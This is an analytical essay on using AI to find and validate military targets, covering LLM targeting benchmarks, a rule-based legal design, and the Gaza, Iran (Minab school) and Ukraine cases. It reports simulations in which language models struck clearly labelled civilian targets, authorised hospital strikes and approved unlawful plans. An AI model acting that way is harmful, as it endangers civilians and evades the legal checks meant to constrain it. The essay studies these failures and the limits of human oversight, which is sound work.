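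GPT-4o did much worse when it had to act. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models played the governments of six countries for 14 turns, choosing from a list of 30 actions. GPT-4o struck at least one purely civilian target in about a third of its runs, Llama 3.1 in 66.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7 percent. The list plainly labelled these targets, for example as a civilian hospital or a refugee camp, so the models did not misidentify them. Playing a government at war differs from reviewing a target folder, and all three models are now old. Still, a model that can state the principle of distinction in an exam may not apply it when pursuing another goal.

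In Li and colleagues' military scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0 percent of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied at 31.0 percent, and at 7.5 percent after it was compressed to save memory. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected, a mistake that a simple no-strike check would catch. Their results matter because weapons that have to carry their own computers may be unable to run larger models.

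The stronger models made subtler mistakes. In one scenario, rebels hold a building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 cited the law and refused to shell the building because it might collapse onto the hospital. It then ordered snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, which could have set off an explosion beside the hospital.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to validation itself. They gave 27 plans to five models and compared the models' classifications of each plan as lawful or unlawful with those of human experts. Without a checklist, the models agreed with the experts 71.1 percent of the time on average and classified 20 percent of the lawful plans as unlawful. With a checklist that military lawyers had written for the purpose, agreement rose to 88.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 got 25 of the 27 right with the checklist.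 Both of its mistakes were approvals of unlawful plans, which is the worse kind of error for a validator. The percentages imply that 14 of the plans were unlawful, so it approved one in seven of them.

With so few cases, one different answer would move a model's score by almost four points. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, which may do better. The gain from the checklist is probably more lasting, because it came from lawyers doing part of the legal thinking in advance. The main compliance scores are also weakened because three of the nine models under test graded the plans as a panel.

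### A targeting system written as formulas

Another approach is to write the legal tests as explicit rules. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers) proposes a structure for such a system based on the targeting cycle, and *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) develops it in more detail. In the proposed hybrid, machine learning may interpret the sensor data, but explicit rules carry out the legal tests so that investigators can later see why the system chose an attack.

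The system takes in intelligence, the general state of operations, the commander's goals and a list of forbidden weapons and uses. It uses these to generate possible attacks, each combining a target, a weapon and a method of delivery. One module removes attacks on people or objects that the law protects. Others predict the possible results of each remaining attack and their probabilities, then score each result for military advantage and harm to civilians. The system multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds up the products, so a 20 percent chance of killing five civilians counts as one expected death.

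Each attack then has to pass five tests:

- No other target would bring a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians, as Article 57(3) requires.
- The ratio of expected harm to expected advantage does not exceed a fixed limit, which represents proportionality.
- No other available attack has a better ratio, which represents the duty to minimise harm.
- The attack achieves the commander's minimum goals.
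- It breaks no treaty on weapons.

The output is a list of the attacks that pass, ranked by military advantage. If the list is empty, no lawful attack meets the commander's goals.

Suppose, using invented scores, that bombing the drone warehouse by day scores 10 for advantage and 6 for expected harm, while using a smaller bomb at night scores 9 and 1. If the system allows a ratio of harm to advantage of at most 0.5, it rejects the daytime attack (0.6) and accepts the night attack (about 0.11). If the commander also requires an advantage of at least 9.5, the system rejects both attacks and proposes nothing.

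It is easy to make mistakes when translating law into formulas. The 2023 version measures the well-being of civilians instead of the harm to them, and its proportionality formula, as printed, appears to be reversed. For the same effect on civilians, an attack fails the test if its military advantage is too high. This is presumably a slip, and readers can find it because the formula is explicit, but the same mistake would be much harder to spot inside a neural network.

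Zurek and colleagues assume that the framework's module for distinction works, so the framework leaves the central and hardest part of validation unsolved. They expect software to be able to tell military from civilian aircraft in the near future, but acknowledge that judging whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities is much harder.

Kwik and colleagues see scoring military advantage and civilian harm as the main difficulty. Everyone agrees that ten civilian deaths are worse than five, but reasonable commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. A program needs a number for each, which people would have to supply by writing a formula or by scoring many examples for a machine to learn from. People also set the goals, choose which tests to delegate, and have to know how reliable the system is. The commander remains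 legally responsible. Kwik and colleagues call their design deliberately optimistic and do not claim that anyone could build it.

### What a flag is worth when lawful targets are rare

Even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the targets it proposes. The result depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of lawful targets that the software flags. Specificity, *c*, is the share of everything else that it correctly leaves alone. The third, *p*, is the share of lawful targets among all the candidates it examines. The share of flagged candidates that really are lawful targets is then:

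*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

The share of the software's flags that are correct depends on how common lawful targets are, as well as on the software's accuracy. Software with a sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent flags 95 percent of lawful targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian buildings. If 500 of 1,000 buildings are lawful targets, it flags 475 of them and 25 civilian buildings, so 95 percent of its flags are correct. If only 20 are lawful targets, it flags 19 of them and 49 civilian buildings, so about 28 percent of its flags are correct.

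| Lawful targets among the candidates | Correct flags at 95% specificity | Correct flags at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% |
| 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% |

*Sensitivity is 95 percent throughout.*

A legal standard of certainty applies to the particular building, so the relevant figure is the share of flags that are correct, not the software's advertised accuracy. If only 28 percent of flags are correct, a flag alone fails even Norway's test of "more likely than not". For 90 percent of flags to be correct when one candidate in 50 is lawful, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian building in 460. Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. If developers set the scores using test data in which half the examples were lawful targets, a score of 95 percent will be far too high in a town where very few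 buildings are lawful targets.

Searching a whole population is the extreme case. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or calls made, and flags anyone who matches at least 15 suspicious ones. If an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each attribute, the system flags about one innocent person in 4,400. In a city with a million innocent people, it would flag about 226 of them. If the city also had 100 fighters and the system flagged them all, they would make up less than a third of those flagged.

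More evidence about a flagged candidate can correct much of this. If a second, equally accurate check also flags a building, and its errors are independent of the first check's errors, the chance that the building is a lawful target rises from 28 to 88 percent. A second program trained on the same images would probably make many of the same errors, so its agreement would raise that chance much less.

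Software that is unfit to validate targets can still be useful for finding them. In the example with 20 lawful targets, it cuts 1,000 buildings to 68 and misses one lawful target. The three reviewers have 360 working hours in three weeks, which is too few to check 1,000 candidates at two hours per folder. Checking 68 would take them 136 hours.

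## What happened when armed forces used AI to produce and check targets?

Tests of separate tasks can't show how software performs in a wartime headquarters, where commanders want targets quickly and some of the intelligence is years old. Evidence of wartime performance comes from a handful of cases, much of it through leaks, official statements and unpublished government inquiries. One of the best documented targeting failures involved no AI, so it is a useful baseline.

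### A human baseline: the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The crew hit the coordinates in their orders. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had meant to nominate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, which stood about 300 metres away.

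George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to Congress that July. An officer had the arms agency's street address but no map that showed the building, so the officer estimated its position from addresses on nearby streets. Soldiers learn this technique for land navigation, and it gives only a rough location. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996, even though American officials had visited the new building several times since.

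Reviewers further up the chain then compared the coordinates in the target file with those in the database. They matched because both came from the same original work, and Tenet described the process as circular. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and told colleagues so by telephone, but the mission went ahead.

Tenet insisted that nobody had knowingly targeted the embassy, an explanation China has never accepted. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation, because the aircrew had received the wrong target and senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency.

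The arms agency may well have been a military objective, but staff mistook another building for it, and the bombs hit that building. Haste does not explain the mistake, because staff began preparing the target in mid-April and had about three weeks.

### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army acknowledges the Gospel, software that recommends buildings and other sites as targets. In November 2023 it wrote on its website that the system helped it produce targets quickly, and that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a human analyst's identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day. By the army's count, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, nearly 430 a day.

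The account of Lavender, which marks people instead of buildings, comes mainly from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The journalist Yuval Abraham published their testimony in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, and shared it with The Guardian. According to these officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. About two weeks into the war, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

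At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake. It also understates the legal problem, because the sample was reportedly checked for links to Hamas, which do not by themselves make someone a lawful target. The officers said those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, people who shared a fighter's name, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned.

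The officers also described a failure that occurred after a target was approved. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man entered his family home. Sometimes he left before the bomb fell and nobody checked whether he was still there, so the strike killed his family but not him.

The army denies the central allegation. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the army's directives.

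Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's earlier public remarks. The Guardian later reported on a video of a 2023 conference at which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning in the 2021 Gaza war to find previously unknown Hamas commanders by their similarity to known ones. The officer added that people, not the software, made the decisions. The video supports the claim that Israel has used software to predict who belongs to an armed group, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the predictions in 2023. The review times and the error rate remain allegations, though several officers gave broadly consistent accounts. The army could settle much of this by publishing its review logs.

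### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Palantir, a data analytics company, built the platform, which combines intelligence from many sources. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as a program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which reduces work that once took hours or days to minutes. Five people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post (2026) that the Israeli military was also using Maven.

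The platform also ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reported that the combination helped generate and prioritise targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters because target development starts with points of interest, and a target should be validated before it is prioritised.

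None of the accounts describes software giving the final approval. Human commanders approved the strikes, but it is unclear how much they checked the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

We cannot tell from the strike rate how long anyone looked at a target, because many people can review targets at once and planners can validate fixed sites months before a war. War on the Rocks therefore oversimplifies when it presents 86 seconds, the average interval between strikes at a thousand a day, as the time available for each targeting decision. Officials gave stronger evidence of time pressure when they told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time available to finalise targets, according to Hindustan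 Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Relying on software to find more targets is riskier at that point, because a larger share of its proposals will be wrong when few lawful targets remain among the candidates.

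### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Military Times reports that, in satellite images analysed by Amnesty International, a wall separating the school from the base first appears between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

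Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. A United Nations fact-finding mission later found that the school was the intended point of impact.

Most of the casualty figures come from Iranian officials. In early April the general prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic, and a teacher's unborn child. Earlier, Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Iranian authorities had given The New York Times a total of at least 175. Some later reports give 168 as the total number of dead rather than the number of children. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children. Human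 Rights Watch matched some of the names on lists of victims to those on body bags and caskets.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Preliminary findings leaked within two weeks. According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, CENTCOM created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times added that the agency had never made Iran's navy a high priority and had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China.

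An analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Investigators found that nobody had seen the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information with each other.

According to that account, the planners could not have known that anything was wrong. A more damaging account appeared in July in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Its sources said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's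 target-development platform and called for staff to verify the old intelligence again.

Such a warning would have shown that the folder no longer proved what it once had, which is enough to require another check under the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It would not have shown that the building was a school. The invented drone warehouse was in doubt after three weeks, and the intelligence on Minab apparently described the site as it had been before a wall went up a decade earlier.

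The usual justification for skipping a check, that the target will escape, doesn't apply to a building, and the United States and its ally chose the day the war began. The UN mission's findings suggest a possible reason for haste. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. The leaked American findings instead describe an attack on a naval base. Even if planners believed a commander was there, that would explain their haste that morning but not why the building's entry had gone uncorrected for years.

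American officials have also defended the choice of location. In May, Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base (quoted in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*). The satellite images of the wall count against this, and the UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. Iran may have failed in its own duty to keep civilians away from military objectives. However, a school does not lose its civilian status by being next to a base, and the Protocol states explicitly that one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions.

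### Whether AI played a part

In March, Semafor's sources blamed people working from old information, not AI. According to Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to ask the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar request days earlier.

Bloomberg later reported a different role for AI from the one the lawmakers had asked about. Officials told Bloomberg that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

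The officials and the company could both be right. If Palantir never built Maven to check the age of intelligence, the software did not malfunction when it failed to flag the school. Staff had assumed that a check was taking place when no person or machine was performing it. Automation bias usually means accepting a wrong answer from a machine, but here staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as confirmation that the intelligence was current.

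The accounts from CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources say that commanders bypassed warnings about stale intelligence, while Bloomberg's say that staff waited for warnings that Maven did not give. Perhaps the warnings were in the target database but did not carry over into Maven, or the people who saw them were not the people who relied on Maven. The Pentagon's report might resolve the discrepancy.

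So far nobody has published evidence that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. The documented part of the error, the outdated database entry, predates the use of both systems in the war. On present evidence, AI contributed at most through people's misplaced confidence in it and the pace it made possible.

### What the inquiries have found

The American inquiry is unpublished. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which pointed to US responsibility. Cohen reports that nobody ordered the third stage and that it had still not begun in early July. In that stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One American official said this was because a separate investigation by a general from outside CENTCOM was meant to replace the third stage. The general submitted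 findings to CENTCOM in April. The same official attributed the delay since then to a need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

In October, Bloomberg's sources said that top officials intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, and it had released nothing by 26 November, when O'Connor wrote. Donald Trump, the US president, has conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake may have been to blame, but doubts there can ever be a conclusive report. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it.

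The only published official findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. On 17 September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission as saying that the failure to update the targeting database and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". In the mission's view, US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The US mission in Geneva did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

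The mission had to work without American cooperation or the internal investigation, and acknowledged this in its finding. The war crimes label is also contested. In Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a critic who has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes in this conflict still finds the mission's reasoning unpersuasive. The weak point is probably the question of what the commanders knew. If CNN's sources are right, they knew that some of their intelligence was old. That does not show they knew a particular building was likely to be civilian, though the inference is stronger when the folder is ten years out of date and the building is next to a town. The finding that US forces failed to verify the target is much better supported, because every leaked version of the American findings supports it.

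### Ukraine: weapons that finish the attack themselves

In Gaza and Iran, armed forces used the software at headquarters. The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence about weapons that confirm their own targets, but that evidence is thin.

The common technology there is terminal guidance. An operator watching a drone's camera picks a vehicle and locks onto it, and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that such functions raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. That figure doesn't measure whether the operators chose their targets correctly. The software takes over only the tracking, after a person has gathered the information and judged the vehicle. Once the link is lost, though, nobody can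 call off the attack if the crew climbs out to surrender.

Claims that weapons have found targets on their own come largely from manufacturers. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones, which it said could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, had attacked on a small scale without human oversight. No published investigation has established what those drones hit. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said AI had cut targeting decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, a claim about faster human decisions. The evidence from Ukraine therefore shows that software can follow a target a person has already verified, but not yet how often a weapon verifies one correctly by itself.

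### Where validation broke down

Old data did the most damage in the two cases with the best evidence, Belgrade and Minab. In both, the weapons worked and the paperwork was in order, but the database was years out of date. A human or automated validator that reads only the target folder will approve such a target. The no-strike check is the easiest step to automate, but it would not have flagged the embassy in Belgrade because the list gave its old address. The legal duty extends to keeping such data up to date. Lawfare notes that if US forces failed to update their no-strike lists, calling Minab a mistake would not excuse them.

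Both cases lacked a fresh check that did not depend on the file. Semafor reports that satellite images of Minab showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that analysts could have found them by comparing recent pictures with older ones, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag anything that should disqualify a target, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. The company could presumably have built them earlier if its customer had asked. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features and so don't get them.

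Tempo is a weaker explanation on its own, because the CIA spent three weeks on a single building and still got it wrong. But it does explain why people skip checks already available to them. By CNN's account, the system at Minab issued a warning and commanders overrode it to keep up the supply of targets. In Gaza, by the officers' account, the army kept a human review but cut it to 20 seconds. Lavender is the only case with evidence that the software itself produced large numbers of wrong names, and the army disputes the officers' description of what the software did.

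A person gave the final approval in all of the headquarters cases, so none of them shows what would happen without that approval. An automated system would have prevented the strike on the school if it had suspended every target with expired intelligence and no commander could switch it off. If it had instead relied on its database, it would have approved the strike, as the commanders did, but sooner.

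The record is also skewed, because the public hears about validation mainly when it fails badly. It rarely learns that an analyst or a program removed a clinic from the target list in time, or that a strike hit the wrong building but nobody was inside. Feldstein asked at the hearing to what extent the Pentagon is verifying target accuracy across its thousands of strikes. A good answer is unlikely, because the Defense Department's inspector general found in May that funding had ended for the platform meant to manage data on civilian harm. Without such data, nobody can say whether Minab was the only error among 13,000 targets or one of hundreds.

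## Does human approval of a machine's target count as verification, and who answers for errors?

As far as public accounts show, people approved the targets that headquarters selected in Gaza and Iran. But Article 57 requires verification, and an officer can approve a target without verifying anything about it.

### What an approver needs

The Protocol sets no conditions for reviewing a machine's proposal, but some follow from what it means to verify something. The approver needs evidence about the particular target, time to examine it, the competence to understand it and the authority to reject it. An officer who sees only a name and a score of 87 has no evidence to examine. An officer with twenty seconds to review an hour of drone footage can't watch it. A lieutenant who has to justify rejections to a colonel, but not approvals, will reject few proposals.

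In Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), the research analyst Khyati Singh proposes three similar tests. Operators must be able to explain why the system recommends a target and what the system can't do, such as tell a fighter carrying a weapon from a civilian carrying a shovel. They must also have a realistic amount of time to review the recommendation, and be free to dismiss it even when the system's confidence is high. No treaty contains these tests, but an approver who fails them could hardly claim to have done everything feasible if a better review was practicable.

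The first test is the hardest to apply. An officer who watches the film of the crates and reads the intercepted messages has evidence about the warehouse, whether or not he can explain the software's score. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft therefore goes too far when it argues that an officer who approves a deep-learning system's output is not verifying anything, because nobody can trace how the system reached it. The objection is much stronger when the score is all the officer has, or when the score combines hundreds of weak signs, such as phone habits, that no person could weigh.

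### Where the lawyers disagree

Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The 'Need' for Speed*, argue that the speed and number of machine-generated targets can make human judgement impossible or, in practice, meaningless. They warn of automation bias and also of action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better, so that a longer list of targets leads to more strikes. They also question whether faster decisions are better. The military model of observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the enemy was meant for settings such as air combat, but in a crowded city a patient force may see and understand more.

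*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) objects to treating decision-support software as a mere aid. Dorsey and Bo argue that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and could exclude people from legally important decisions. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) accepts that the software can sometimes help protect civilians, but challenges the assumption that its errors matter little because a person will correct them. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that operators increasingly approve the software's outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. Woodcock and Dorsey add that by removing delays, the software takes away the time people use to verify, doubt and make legal assessments.

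Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point and Reading, defends the software in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses the two systems and relies on media reports, the army's explanations and discussions with targeting experts. In his account, an analyst who receives a suggestion from the Gospel can apparently open the raw intelligence and must apply a written procedure. At least one more senior intelligence officer evaluates the analyst's conclusion, and a planning cell then decides whether and how to attack. Analysts use Lavender to look up people already under suspicion.

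Schmitt therefore considers the criticism about 20-second reviews "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context". Verifying a rocket launcher can be very quick, but verifying a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the time takes far more effort. Schmitt also finds it arguable that failing to use the software could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE similarly describes the Israeli process, in which legal advisers later verify both the factual claims about a target and the lawfulness of attacking it.

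Much of this disagreement is about facts. Bo and Dorsey rely on the intelligence officers' testimony, while Schmitt's description of the systems largely follows the army's. Schmitt calls reports that analysts accept whatever the systems generate "especially troubling", and would presumably not count a quick check of a target's sex as verification.

The legal disagreement is about whether later steps can make up for a hasty early one. They can only if someone in those steps examines evidence of the target's status. A planning cell that chooses the bomb and estimates damage to nearby buildings has not checked whether the man being targeted is a fighter. The Belgrade target went through several reviews, but they added no new evidence. Judging whether 20 seconds was enough requires knowing what everyone else in the process examined, and Israel has not published the procedure.

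### How many errors the reviewer catches

Wolf takes a more practical approach, in which the reviewer's job is to catch false positives, meaning civilians and civilian objects that the software wrongly classified as targets. The value of the review depends on the share of these errors that the reviewer detects. In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 people as targets, 100 of whom are civilians. Two reviewers could sign the same forms, but one who detects 10 percent of the errors would leave 90 civilians on the list, while one who detects 80 percent would leave 20.

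Wolf describes two ways to catch such errors. In a "human plausibility test", the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the data and judges whether the target looks right. Whether this works probably depends on the time available, the reviewer's training and working hours, and how easy the system is to understand. Alternatively, the reviewer can check something that the software hasn't used. Checking that Lavender's targets were male is a weak version of this. If the list included 100 civilians and 95 were men, the check would remove only five. Recent evidence of what each person was doing would remove far more, but would take longer to get.

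Since reviewers miss errors, Wolf also wants precautions before a proposal reaches them. Armed forces should measure how often the features they look for produce false positives, so they can choose better features or demand a closer match. In Wolf's example, people who match a profile completely are real targets 99 percent of the time, but only half of the real targets do. If the force accepts a 90 percent match, it finds more of the real targets but also lists more civilians as targets.

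Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and therefore obligatory, when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military burden. If 20% of a system's proposals are wrong, halving the error rate spares 100 civilians in every 1,000 proposals. If 1% are wrong, halving it spares five. The law could therefore require the improvement only for the worse system, even if the burden is the same for both.

Attackers can increase these burdens by setting themselves a tight deadline, but Human Rights Watch holds that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. Wolf also sets a minimum standard that applies regardless of the burden. If the features produce an extremely high rate of false positives and the reviewers don't correct it, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

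An army could measure its reviewers' detection rate by adding buildings it knows to be civilian to their queue and counting how many they reject. Airports test security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with ten or seven seconds each and parts of the aircraft obscured.

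After answering, participants usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct, whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was highest, at 25 percent, for people with a moderate background in AI, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. People also deferred more in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, and when the algorithm was supposedly well tested, by about 1.7 points. Each extra correct answer during practice lowered the rate by about one point.

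Changing an answer does not by itself show bias, because some of the advice was right. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so many of them had no good reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

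| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed it after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, but in both sets of figures the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the civilians barely did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, though they can't prove it.

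A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets were much better at the task, so they had more reason to keep their first answer. Their attention to testing was also less useful than it looks, because Horowitz and Kahn made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the testing described on the label. An officer who trusts targeting software because he heard in a briefing that it was extensively tested is in the same position, unless the test conditions resembled those where he is using it.

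Cadets differ from serving targeting officers, and recognising an aircraft is much simpler than judging a target folder. More importantly, participants in both studies gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An officer who reviews a list from Lavender or Maven sees the machine's proposal first and may never form an independent view. Neither experiment measured how often people catch errors in that situation.

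Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore become worse at catching errors as the software improves. According to the research that Kahn and colleagues summarise, the best remedies are designs that make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, so adding written reasons to a score may do harm.

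### When the person is wrong and the machine is right

People make mistakes that software does not cause, because they get tired and frightened and notice what fits their expectations. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. The US Navy's inquiry described the error more narrowly, finding that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

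The opposite happened in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to errors in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. Schmitt's Lieber Institute article likewise warns that trusting a machine too much or too little endangers civilians, and expects commanders in particular to trust their own judgement over a machine's.

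*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a first-hand example from Afghanistan. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

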